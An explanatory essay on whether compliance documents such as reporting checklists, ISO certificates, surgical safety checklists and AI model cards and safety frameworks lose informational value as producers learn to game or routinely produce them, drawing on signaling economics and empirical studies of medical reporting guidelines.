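# Do safety certifications and AI model cards lose signal as developers learn to produce them?

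## What does it mean for a certificate or a safety report to lose signal?

A compliance document is any certificate, checklist, badge or report that a producer issues or obtains to show outsiders that it met a standard. Manufacturers hold certificates for quality management, scientists fill in checklists before a journal will print their results, and companies that build large AI systems publish reports on how they tested them. Outsiders use these documents because they cannot see what they care about. A document loses signal when it should change a reader's mind less than it used to.

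### Why outsiders need documents at all

Buyers' other ways of judging quality, such as experience and warranties, often fail. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics, gives several examples. A driver whose brakes wear out early may struggle to find out why. A hospital patient who fares badly cannot easily tell whether the staff were to blame, and nobody has enough open-heart operations to learn from experience. Hospitals almost never offer warranties. Third parties have long helped buyers judge quality. From 1894, a bureau set up by American fire underwriters tested electrical fittings for a fee, which let makers of sound fittings distinguish themselves from makers of bad ones.

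The gap between what developers and outsiders know is wider with AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, outsiders mostly don't know what data developers used to train a model, what safety problems came up during development, or how the model did on internal tests. They can't rebuild a leading model to check, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Ordinary use doesn't help much either, since someone who talks to a chatbot every day for a year learns whether it writes decent emails but almost nothing about whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen.

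Dranove and Jin treat a seller's own statements as quality disclosure if someone independent can verify them, and as marketing otherwise. An AI developer's account of its own internal tests does not fit clearly into either category.

### The documents

Three of the older kinds have existed long enough for researchers to study their results. A reporting checklist is a form on which researchers confirm that their paper describes particular features of the study, such as how they assigned patients or animals to groups. A preregistration badge is a mark that a journal prints on an article if the researchers publicly recorded their plan before collecting or analyzing the data. An ISO certificate is an outside auditor's statement that a firm's management system meets a standard of the International Organization for Standardization. Such a certificate can concern procedures alone. *Means versus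 Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) contrasts ISO 14000, the environmental standard, which concerns improvements in process, with the Forest Stewardship Council's label, which sets absolute requirements for performance. A firm that pollutes heavily but manages its pollution in an orderly way could honestly hold the ISO certificate.

AI developers have added their own documents, beginning with the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany each released model, stating its intended uses, the uses it does not suit, and its test results broken down by demographic group. Commercial face-recognition systems had been failing on darker-skinned women, and people discovered the failures only after the systems were in use. The paper compares the card to TRIPOD, a reporting guideline in medicine,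 so the AI documents and the scientific checklists are more closely related than they look.

A system card is a longer report that a developer publishes with a major AI release, covering safety tests and safeguards. A red-team attestation is a signed or published statement that people or automated systems attacked a model to find its weaknesses, along with their conclusions. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The best known is the responsible scaling policy first published in 2023 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Twelve developers had such a framework by late 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer makes its case for how large the overall risk from its models is.

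A system card mostly describes what a developer has done, while a framework consists mostly of promises, which readers can judge only by what the developer does later.

### Signal as a likelihood ratio

Signal is how much seeing a document should change a reader's estimate of the hidden quality. The likelihood ratio puts a number on it:

likelihood ratio = share of careful producers who issue the document ÷ share of careless producers who issue it

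A reader multiplies the odds that a producer is careful, estimated before seeing the document, by this ratio to get the odds after seeing it. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same and the reader has learned nothing about whether the producer is careful.

Suppose that 50 of 100 AI developers are careful and 50 are careless. At first, 40 of the careful developers and 5 of the careless ones publish a safety report. Careful developers are then 8 times as likely to publish as careless ones (80% versus 10%), a likelihood ratio of 8, and a developer that publishes has an 89% chance of being careful (40 out of 45). Some years later, nearly all the developers have learned to write the report, and 49 careful ones and 45 careless ones publish. The likelihood ratio has dropped to about 1.1, and the chance that a publisher is careful has dropped to 52% (49 out of 94), close to the 50% chance for a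 developer picked at random. Economists call this pooling, because good and bad producers issue the same document and readers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

Among developers who don't publish a report, 10 of 55 (18%) are careful at first and 1 of 6 (17%) are careful later, so the share hardly changes. A missing report is therefore still a bad sign even after a published one has stopped being a good sign. People who complain that "everybody has one now" easily overlook this because they are thinking only of published reports.

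This offers little reassurance, though, because the warning now covers only 6 developers, down from 55. Someone who guessed that every publisher was careful and every non-publisher careless would have been right for 85 of the 100 developers at the start, but for only 54 later.

In theory, buyers can learn from a producer's silence. If producers know their own quality and can prove it cheaply, the best will disclose it, then the next best will follow to avoid being lumped in with the rest, until only the worst stay silent. Economists call this unraveling. Similarly, Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that certificates sellers can choose to buy inform the market even when a seller doesn't buy one. But Dranove and Jin report that unraveling often fails to occur in practice. One reason is that some producers don't know their own quality, so a bad producer can hide among them. A small AI company that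 has never tested its model for dangerous capabilities is silent for a different reason from a large one that tested its model and disliked the results.

The same arithmetic applies to anything inside a document. Suppose that of the 94 later publishers, 30 careful ones and 3 careless ones print the results of a test that their model failed. A reader who finds such a result can be about 91% sure that the developer is careful, even though the existence of the report is almost no evidence of care. Whether a class of documents is still informative therefore depends on which feature the reader looks at and which hidden quality the reader wants to know about.

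### Five complaints under one word

People disillusioned with a certificate tend to call it a ritual, an idea with a history in sociology. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that schools, hospitals and firms adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them, whether or not the structures help with the work. For example, a sick worker must see a doctor who follows accepted procedures, and whether the treatment works matters less. Meyer and Rowan called the resulting gap between an organization's formal policy and its daily practice decoupling. Organizations keep inspection light because close inspection would expose the gap. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations in one industry to look alike on paper but differ a good deal in practice, which is a sociological description of pooling.

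Power (1999), in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, describes how, from the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. Power argued that people expected more of these audits than the audits could deliver, and that organizations changed in order to be auditable, building control systems and reporting lines for inspectors to examine. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, allows that accounting for a value can also make it visible and workable inside an organization that had only talked about it before. The same could happen with AI safety, since a team that must fill a chapter of a system card at least has grounds to ask for staff and computing time.

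Still, "ritual" covers at least five different complaints, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes people who say a document has lost signal mean only that everyone now submits one. When a journal makes a checklist compulsory, every author hands one in, so having a checklist no longer distinguishes one author from another. This can happen without anyone cheating, and the authors' answers may still be informative.

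Gaming is effort that improves the document without improving what the document is about, as when a developer hires better writers for its safety report but leaves its safety team unchanged. What a company does can also differ from what its documents say for reasons other than gaming. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (2012), Crilly, Zollo and Hansen used 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations to show that firms under identical pressures let their practices diverge from their stated policies in different ways and for different reasons. Some of this was intentional, and some emerged because local units responded without coordinating across the firm. If an AI company's framework promises a test that nobody ran, the company may have meant to deceive, or two teams may each have assumed that the other was running it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which, and they may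 not even learn that the test is missing. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it often remains unclear whether AI companies follow their own frameworks.

An accurate document can also leave out what matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that existing frameworks give some risks less emphasis than others, including unlawful surveillance and intimate images made without consent. A framework might therefore be good evidence that a developer takes care over biological weapons without showing anything about surveillance. The template itself can allow omissions, as when Mitchell and colleagues gave the model card a section on training data but conceded that developers might be unable to fill it in, and asked for minimal information in that case.

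Organizations can also follow a practice faithfully without getting the intended result. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguished this means–ends gap from the policy–practice gap that Meyer and Rowan had in mind, and judged it the more prevalent and consequential of the two. Organizations with a means–ends gap become more complicated, reform themselves perpetually and often divert resources from their core goals. Wijen expects the gap wherever outsiders have trouble observing practices, tracing causes and measuring results. AI safety fits that description well, since current tests do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before release. A developer could run every test in its framework, report each one truthfully, and still release a dangerous model. In the example of the 100 developers, estimating whether a developer is careful would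 then be estimating the wrong thing.

Wijen argues that compliance with a standard can improve while results get worse. To stop firms from adopting a standard in name only, standard-setters write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives, but such rules suit complicated and varied circumstances badly. This argument is conceptual and not based on measurement. If it is right, cracking down on gaming can undermine the results the standard was meant to achieve.

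Finally, people may stop reading the document, even if it hasn't changed. Its likelihood ratio could still be 8, but it would not change anyone's estimate if nobody read it, and better auditing will not fix that.

### When a weaker signal is good news

Suppose instead that 40 of the careless developers in the example became careful as they learned to write reports, perhaps because writing one forced them to run the tests. There are now 90 careful developers, of whom 88 publish, and 10 careless ones, of whom 6 publish. The public sees 94 reports from 100 developers, the same as when the careless developers learned to write reports but stayed careless.

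The table compares the cases, and all its numbers are invented. The developers' track records are based on the assumption that 2 in 100 careful developers and 20 in 100 careless ones have a serious incident each year.

| | At first | Later: careless developers only learned to write reports | Later: most careless developers became careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful / careless developers | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 90 / 10 |
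| Of these, publish a report | 40 / 5 | 49 / 45 | 88 / 6 |
| Likelihood ratio | 8 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Chance that a publisher is careful | 89% | 52% | 94% |
| Yearly incidents per 100 publishers | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Yearly incidents per 100 non-publishers | 17 | 17 | 14 |

The likelihood ratio collapses in both later cases, but the reader has been let down in only one of them. In the other, the reader can trust a publisher more than ever, and the report adds little only because most developers now deserve trust before anyone opens it. A falling ratio is therefore not enough to show decline, and a count of how many producers hold the document is even weaker evidence.

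A certificate can stop distinguishing careful developers from careless ones either because every developer has become careful or because it goes to careful and careless developers alike. Telling these cases apart requires comparing incidents among holders and non-holders over time. A comparison at a single date can mislead badly, because the two groups would have the same incident rate in both cases, low in the first and high in the second. The difference shows in whether the holders' own incident rate fell or rose.

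A good comparison of certified and uncertified firms can answer a buyer's question without answering a regulator's. The buyer only wants to know whether certified firms are better, even if the certificate merely attracted firms that were already good. A regulator considering making the certificate compulsory needs to know whether getting certified improves firms, so researchers must follow the same firms from before certification to after. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), a paper on corporate social responsibility, calls for a similar shift, from asking whether companies carry out their programs to asking how the programs affect society and the environment.

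The necessary records are sparse for AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the lack of incident reporting and monitoring as a reason why nobody can say how well current practices reduce risk. The field also has only a few dozen developers, and those that don't publish safety reports may be a handful of companies, so one bad year at one of them would change the result substantially.

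## Why would a signal weaken as its producers gain skill?

AI developers have left few records of outcomes, so it helps to know what would make a signal fade in principle. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which began the economics of signaling, considers employers who cannot see how productive an applicant will be and judge by education instead. Education can be informative even if it teaches nothing useful, provided less capable applicants need more time, effort or money to get it. If what they need doesn't depend on capability, everyone offered the same pay for education will get the same amount of it, and employers will learn nothing.

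### When the cost difference disappears

In Spence's example, less capable workers are worth 1 to an employer and more capable ones are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less capable 1 and the more capable ½. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else, so that reaching y* raises a worker's pay by 1. Reaching y* is then worthwhile for more capable workers if it is below 2, but for less capable workers only if it is below 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly and confirms what employers believed about education. A requirement of 1.9 sorts them no better than 1.1 but costs the capable workers more, so a certificate isn't more informative just because it is more onerous.

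The same reasoning applies to AI developers, with a safety report in place of education. A careful developer has already run the tests that the report describes. A careless one must run them or find a way to write the report without them. Practice, consultants, templates and software that drafts model cards all reduce the cost of reporting, but the effect on the signal depends on whose costs fall. If a unit of reporting comes to cost careless developers 0.75 instead of 1, only requirements between 1.33 and 2 still separate the groups. At 0.5, the same cost as for careful developers, no requirement does. If a template instead halves the cost for everyone, to 0.5 and 0.25, the old requirements fail but any requirement between 2 and 4 works. Raising the requirement can therefore restore the signal when everyone's costs have fallen in proportion, but not when careless developers can write the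 report at the same cost as careful ones.

The decline can be gradual because readers respond to it. Spence described a loop in which employers hire people, find out how good they are and adjust what they pay the next applicants. Suppose half of the developers are careful and the requirement is 1.2. Careless developers don't publish at first, since the report would cost them 1.2 and earn them 1. If their cost falls to 0.8, some of them start publishing. Readers notice that the report means less, and its reward shrinks until it reaches 0.8 and no more careless developers want to publish. At that point, a quarter of the careless developers and all of the careful ones publish, and the likelihood ratio is 4. If the careless developers' cost falls to 0.67, half of them publish and the ratio is 2.

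Spence assumed that applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. That assumption doesn't fit AI developers, which are few and publish reports repeatedly. A developer might disclose that a test is missing because it wants readers to believe its next report. But hiding the gap would only hurt its reputation if outsiders eventually found out.

### Quality and gaming skill in one document

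Some careless developers are very good at the paperwork that makes them look careful. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this by giving each producer two hidden traits: its natural action, which is what it would do if it had no interest in impressing anyone, and its gaming ability, which is how easily it can do more than that. In web search, for instance, a site's relevance is its natural action, and its owner's skill at raising its search ranking is the gaming ability.

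A simple case shows how the two get mixed up. Let η be a producer's true quality, γ its gaming skill and a how good its document looks. Let s be the stakes, or how much the producer gains when readers think better of it. The producer chooses a to maximize

s × (reader's estimate of quality) − (a − η)² / (2γ)

The second term is the cost of inflating the document. It grows with the square of the inflation and is lower for skilled gamers. (Frankel and Kartik (2020), in slides on *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, write the cost without the 2, which only changes the scale on which s is measured.)

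Suppose readers raise their estimate by β for each extra unit of a. Another unit of inflation then earns the producer sβ and costs it (a − η)/γ, so the producer stops where the two are equal:

a = η + sβγ

Readers know that documents are inflated on average and subtract the average. They can't tell whether a particular document looks good because of high quality or high gaming skill. If the two traits are independent and each has a variance of 1, the variance of the documents is 1 + s²β², of which quality contributes 1. Sensible readers give a document a weight equal to quality's share of the variance:

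β = 1 / (1 + s²β²), or equivalently β + s²β³ = 1

So β is both the weight readers give the document and the share of the variation in documents that true quality explains. The last row of the table assumes that both traits follow bell curves.

| Stakes (s) | 0 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation per unit of gaming skill (sβ) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Share of variation that true quality explains (β) | 100% | 50% | 20% |
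| Chance that an above-average document comes from an above-average producer | 100% | 75% | 65% |

At stakes of 2, a producer with quality one unit above average and average gaming skill issues the same document as a producer with average quality and gaming skill one unit above average. Readers give each half a unit of credit. When the stakes rise fivefold, to 10, inflation only doubles, because readers become more skeptical and reward inflation less.

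In this example, readers who still take every safety report at face value do worse than readers who ignore the reports. At stakes of 2, believing every report gives an average squared error of at least 4. Ignoring the reports and assuming that every producer is average gives an error of 1, and weighting the reports properly gives 0.5.

Economists usually summarize this as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. "Collapse" is too strong for the case above, where a fifth of the variation still reflects quality at stakes of 10. In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim, now called Campbell's law, that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more they corrupt both the indicator and the activity it is supposed to monitor. The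 equations don't include corruption of the activity, because they treat true quality as fixed.

### Who gets better at gaming, and who is reading

The signal weakens because developers differ in their skill at gaming it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) points out that if all developers were equally skilled, the document would reveal quality completely, whatever the stakes. Every document would be inflated by the same amount, and readers who knew that amount could subtract it.

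Whether practice weakens a signal depends on how it changes the spread in producers' gaming skill. When the stakes are 2, the share that quality explains stays at 50% if practice adds the same amount to everyone's skill. It falls to 34% if practice doubles everyone's skill, because the gaps between producers double too. It rises to 68% if the less skilled producers catch up enough to halve the spread. A new kind of document may be least reliable in its middle years, when some producers have hired consultants and others have not.

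A signal's value also depends on whether producers who are good at gaming it tend to make better products. Frankel and Kartik suggest that students with better schooling also get more help with test preparation, whereas sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. At stakes of 2, a correlation of 0.5 between quality and gaming skill raises the share of the signal's variation that quality explains to 75%, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 25%. For AI developers, the correlation could be positive or negative. A large company can afford both a safety team and skilled writers, but a company that spends heavily on its image may do so because it has little safety work to show.

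When all developers get equally better at producing a safety document, a pass/fail result can stop distinguishing careful firms from careless ones. Suppose the pass mark is 6, and a careful firm would naturally score 8 and a careless one 4. If both learn to add 3 points, both pass. A reader who saw their scores of 11 and 7 could still tell them apart, but both firms get the same certificate. A certifier that knew about the 3 points could fix this by raising the pass mark to 9. Scores also lose information if the scale has a maximum. If it stopped at 10, the careful firm would score 10 instead of 11, and the gap between the firms would shrink from 4 points to 3. Badges and ISO certificates are mostly pass/fail. A system card contains numbers and descriptions that vary, so a reader can in principle still compare two of them after every developer has learned to write one.

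Frankel and Kartik show that new readers can make a document less informative for its existing readers. Suppose only investors read a safety report, and the stakes are 2. If insurers then begin to set premiums by it and regulators begin to use it to decide whom to inspect, the stakes rise to 10, and the share of variation that reflects quality drops from 50% to 20% for everybody, including the investors. The insurers and regulators still learn more than they would without the report, so this isn't an argument for secrecy in general. But a document that engineers wrote candidly for other engineers may become less candid when a regulator starts to read it.

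Making a document harder to game doesn't always help. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) analyzes markets where evaluations set prices, as when a safety score determines a premium. If gaming accounts for most of the variation in the score, making the score somewhat harder to game can increase gaming, because readers' trust in the score grows faster than its exposure to gaming shrinks. The paper finds that this never happens where evaluations allocate a fixed number of places by rank, as when a government picks the three best suppliers. Designers can account for such responses in their scoring rules, and *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) finds that a coarser score sometimes leaves readers better informed.

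### Proxy compliance

So far each producer's true quality has been fixed, but in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), an AI vendor chooses how much to spend on reducing harm. The vendor also chooses how much evidence about its system to make available. Its customer is a deployer, a business that builds the system into its own work. The deployer buys only if the evidence reaches a fixed minimum, such as the documentation its purchasing rules demand, and then decides how closely to monitor the system. A regulator can penalize the vendor for harm when usable evidence exists, which is more likely if the vendor has made more evidence available and the deployer has monitored the system more closely.

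The vendor provides only the minimum required, because anything more would cost money and make penalties more likely. It reduces harm only as far as the expected penalties justify. Those penalties are low when a deployer can't easily switch vendors, because the deployer can do little with what it finds and so has little reason to monitor. Burnat and Davidson use the term proxy compliance for the result, in which the vendor meets the visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

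In a worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing, and eliminating that risk would be best for society. Meeting the minimum standard for evidence costs the vendor one ninth as much as full mitigation.

| | Mitigation (0.60 is best) | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is hard, no independent audit | 0.23 | 37% |
| Switching is easier, no independent audit | 0.33 | 27% |
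| Switching is easier, strong independent audit | 0.60 | 0% |

The vendor supplies the same amount of evidence in all three cases.

Independent audits have the largest effect in the example, and a strong enough audit works even if switching remains hard. The vendor also does more to prevent harm if incidents reach the regulator through a channel it doesn't control, or if it is liable for harm regardless of its paperwork. Demanding more evidence helps too. With a deployer that does no monitoring, raising the minimum requirement from 0.2 to 0.5 increases mitigation from 0.18 to 0.39, because the regulator can use the extra evidence against the vendor. Extra documentation that could never support a penalty would have no effect, and Burnat and Davidson warn that audits can become ceremonial in the same way.

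The model has one vendor and one round of decisions, and its numbers are illustrative. The deployer can also see how much the vendor has done to prevent harm, so the documents have no hidden quality to reveal and the model cannot show a signal weakening. The model does explain how a deployer could know that a vendor is doing too little, hold a complete set of documents, and buy anyway.

### If writing the document teaches the practice

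Frankel and Kartik assume that effort spent on looking good improves nothing that readers care about. This is doubtful for safety reports. The easiest way for a developer to report a test for dangerous capabilities may be to run one, and the developer may then learn something useful from the results. Similarly, Power observes that accounting for a value can make it workable inside an organization. The rival prediction, then, is that producers who learn to write the document also learn the practice it describes.

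Frankel and Kartik note that readers should give a document more weight if the effort behind it is productive. In the linear case, suppose that half of everything a producer adds to its document is real improvement and half is show. At stakes of 2, true quality (now including the improvement) explains 89% of the variation in documents, compared with 50% when all of the addition is show. At stakes of 10, it explains 97%, compared with 20%. Higher stakes make the documents more informative in this example because the producers that respond most strongly to the pressure also improve the most. The forecast of decline therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how much of the effort is real improvement, and theory can't determine that share.

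Incident records from before and after each producer starts to publish could help show whether the signal weakens because producers learn to game the documents or because writing them teaches producers to make safer products. If documenting teaches, incidents should fall most among the producers that knew least to begin with. Withdrawing the reward for good documents would also help separate the two explanations. Gamed documents should get worse at once, because producers would no longer gain anything by inflating them, whereas a team that has learned to run a useful test may well keep running it.

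Both accounts could be right about different parts of the same document. A developer can't easily report a test's results, date and number of attempts without either running the test or lying. Readers learn nothing when a developer states that it takes testing seriously, because any developer can write that.

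## Does a completed checklist show that the work was done?

Since the 1990s, medical journals have asked researchers for specific statements about their methods, and other researchers have checked whether the published papers contain them. A few have run randomized trials of the checklists.

### What PRISMA asks for

A systematic review collects the studies on a question by an explicit method and combines their findings. Doctors use such reviews to decide which treatments work, but review authors have not always explained their methods. Page and Moher (2017), in *Evaluations of the uptake and impact of the Preferred Reporting Items*, recall that Cynthia Mulrow examined 50 medical review articles from 1985 and 1986 and found only one whose authors clearly specified how they had found, chosen and appraised the studies. An international group drew up a reporting guideline called QUOROM in 1999.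 PRISMA, a 27-item checklist for reporting systematic reviews, replaced it in 2009. Page, Moher and colleagues (2021) write in *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* that the latest version aims for complete and accurate reporting, so that decision-makers can assess whether to trust a review and others can repeat it.

PRISMA covers what authors report, so a poor review can satisfy it. Authors who searched only one database meet the item on information sources if they name the database and say when they searched it, and authors who never registered a plan for their review meet the item on registration if they say so. A completed PRISMA checklist should therefore mean that readers can find what they need to judge the review.

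### Which items authors leave out

Page and Moher pooled 57 studies that had compared 6,487 systematic reviews with PRISMA, including 2,382 reviews from 2010 or later. More than 80% of the later reviews met each of 12 items, most of them easy, such as calling the paper a systematic review in its title or giving a reason for writing it. Fewer than 67% met each of these nine:

- whether a protocol or registration exists (21%)
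- the full search strategy
- how the authors assessed the risk of bias in each study, and what they found (two items)
- how they assessed bias across the whole set of studies, and what they found (two items)
- what additional analyses they did, and the results (two items)
- who paid for the review

A skeptical reader would look for several of these first. Page and Moher suggest innocent reasons for the gaps. Some items have several parts, some journals don't accept the supplementary files that a full search strategy needs, and many authors and editors may think some items are unimportant.

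Journals that endorse a guideline tend to publish fuller reports. The best evidence concerns CONSORT, the guideline for randomized trials, and *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) describes the improvements as modest. For PRISMA, Page and Moher found only eight studies of endorsement. None was a controlled experiment, and journals that endorse PRISMA may also have better editors or attract more careful authors. In six of the eight studies, the journals only recommended PRISMA in their instructions, which some authors never read.

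*Enhancing Reporting Quality Using the Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis 2020* (Suda, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 emergency medicine reviews whose authors declared that they used the PRISMA 2020 reporting checklist with 100 whose authors did not. The first group met 72.8% of the applicable items and the second 68.4%, a difference of about two items out of 41 (several of the checklist's 27 items have parts). No review in either group met them all. Only 9 of the 31 reviews in the first group came with the checklist attached. The two groups reported their full search strategies about equally often (52% and 51%), and the first group was less likely to explain how the data had been collected (58% against 69%).

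Suda and colleagues conclude that PRISMA 2020 significantly improved reporting, which is too strong a claim for a comparison of authors who chose to use it with authors who did not. Their confidence interval treats 5,304 ratings of single items as independent, although they come from only 131 reviews, so the result is less certain than the interval suggests. The study also provides little evidence about the value of having a checklist at all, because 78 of the 100 reviews in the comparison group used the 2009 version of PRISMA.

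Some items have become so common that they no longer distinguish one review from another. Among 449 reviews covered by *Systematic review adherence to methodological or reporting quality* (Pussegoda, Turner and colleagues, 2017), only 9% met the QUOROM item for a profile of how many trials the reviewers had found and kept. Of the 131 emergency medicine reviews, 98% met the similar PRISMA item. The samples and the wording differ, so the comparison is rough. Readers are better off with these numbers in nearly every review, but they can no longer infer much about the reviewers from whether a review includes them.

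### When authors tick the box and leave out the information

Blanco and colleagues tested this more directly. They took 12 randomized trials from three journals that publish authors' checklists and compared each checklist with its paper on six important items. Six of the 12 author teams had filled in the wrong version of the checklist for their type of trial. Of the other six, only one had reported everything it claimed to. In one paper, the authors had ticked the item on concealing which treatment came next, but wrote only that someone picked a card blindly for each participant. Blanco and colleagues worry that simply having a completed checklist falsely reassures editors.

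Twelve trials is a small sample, but a larger audit of animal research had similar results. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* covers 250 publications from 2018. In 18 of them, the researchers claimed to follow ARRIVE, the main reporting guideline for animal experiments, but none of the 18 came close to full compliance. Three included a checklist, and the auditors found that important information in these, such as the animals' health, was missing or marked "not relevant".

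### Asking for a checklist and enforcing one

Comparisons like these can't show what would have happened without the checklist. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested this at the journal PLOS ONE in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (IICARus). Between March and June 2015, they randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal experiments either to the usual process or to a request for a completed ARRIVE checklist, with page numbers showing where each item appeared. Authors, academic editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial. If no checklist arrived, staff asked once more, then let the manuscript proceed even without one. Nobody at the journal compared the checklists with the manuscripts.

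The journal accepted 672 of the papers. Trained assessors, who did not know which group a paper belonged to, scored each one against 38 parts of the guideline. No paper in either group complied fully. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant parts in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other, even though 301 of the 332 papers in the checklist group had a completed form. Only the description of how the animals were kept improved clearly, from 52% to 74%. The share of papers that reported whether the people assessing an experiment knew which animals had received the treatment stayed at 19%. Asking for the checklist also added three days to the median time a manuscript spent in the editorial office.

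Nature's journals had a better result with a checklist introduced in May 2013. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (2019) compares papers from before and after the change with papers on similar topics in other journals. The main measure was whether papers on animal studies addressed four matters that affect bias: randomization, blinding (keeping researchers unaware of which animals got which treatment), the choice of sample size, and the exclusion of animals from the analysis. In Nature's journals, the share that addressed all four rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189 (16%). In the other journals, it was 1 of 164 before and 1 of 189 after.

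Most authors who complied did so by stating that they had not taken a precaution. The table shows this for two of the four.

| Animal studies in Nature's journals | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authors reported blinding | 4% | 23% |
| Authors mentioned blinding but did not report using it | 2% | 40% |
| No mention of blinding | 94% | 37% |
| Authors calculated the sample size in advance | 2% | 15% |
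| Authors mentioned such a calculation but did not report doing one | 2% | 49% |
| No mention of such a calculation | 96% | 36% |

The 40% would disappoint anyone who hoped the checklist would make scientists blind their experiments, but an admission that nobody was blinded is very useful to readers. Animal studies that don't report such precautions tend to overestimate effects, and before 2013 readers could seldom tell which studies had taken them. Some of the rise from 4% to 23% may also come from scientists who had always blinded their experiments and started to report it.

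The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their different results. Full compliance was much harder in IICARus, which had 38 parts to satisfy instead of four. That can't be the whole explanation, because the checklist request did not improve PLOS ONE papers even on the four matters that the Nature study measured. Without the request, 1.5% of papers covered all four, compared with 0.9% with it. Nature required its checklist at revision, when publication was in sight, and its editors were heavily involved, while PLOS ONE asked for its checklist at submission and did not check compliance. Still, the Nature study was not randomized, and the journal's editors and reviewers may have become stricter about reporting in general at the same time.

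A small trial suggests that checking completed checklists improves reporting. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting of randomised trials*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) studied 24 manuscripts submitted to BMJ Open with completed CONSORT checklists. On average, the manuscripts adequately reported only about 4.6 of eight core items. For a random half, a specialist compared the checklist with the manuscript and sent the authors a list of what was missing. After revision, those manuscripts averaged 7.0 out of 8, against 5.7 for manuscripts that went through ordinary peer review. The researchers had to estimate scores for six manuscripts that the editors rejected, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

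Each check took 87 minutes. At that rate, checking the roughly 5,000 animal papers that PLOS ONE published each year would take about 7,250 hours, or four people working full time, and ARRIVE is much longer than eight items. That is a real expense, but a large publisher could probably afford it. Publishing calls for more rigor costs less but seems to do less. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric*, which used software to score papers, shows that Nature's average rose by nearly two points around the time of its checklist. The average for PNAS, which had published several calls for more rigor, went from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019.

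### The surgical safety checklist

Reporting checklists are filled in after the work, but the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is meant to change the work itself by having the surgical team go through 19 items together around each operation. Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, tested a program to introduce it at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients before the program with 3,955 after. According to Psych Safety's summary of the study, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the rate of major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

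Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist quickly, and policy in Ontario pushed every hospital to use it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with three months after at 101 hospitals. Each period covered more than 100,000 procedures. Mortality was 0.71% before the checklist, and NEJM Journal Watch reports no difference afterward, once the researchers had adjusted for patients' risks. Complications and readmissions did not improve either.

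One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without completing the steps. In an editorial published with the study, Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, argued that the checklist was not yet being fully used. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, questioned the hospitals' own figures. Others objected that three months is too short for thousands of surgical teams to change their habits.

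A third objection is that the study was too small to detect a benefit. At a rate of 0.71%, roughly 700 patients died in each period. If deaths had fallen by almost half, as in the eight hospitals, more than 300 fewer patients would have died. The difference between two such periods typically varies by about 40 deaths by chance, so a fall of 300 would have been unmistakable. A fall of 5% or 10%, or 35 to 70 deaths, could easily have gone unnoticed. The study's size can't explain why the original result wasn't repeated in Ontario, but the study could have missed a smaller benefit that would still matter to many patients.

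Teams may have only been ticking boxes, or they may have needed time to learn to use the checklist. Deaths should have fallen in later years if teams needed time, but stayed the same if they were only ticking boxes, unless hospitals changed how they used the list. The original study may also have overstated the benefit, because it covered eight hospitals without a control group, and their death rate at the start was twice Ontario's. The Ontario study does show that a hospital's adoption of the checklist was not evidence of a large improvement in safety within three months.

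### Cheap checking and cheap filling-in

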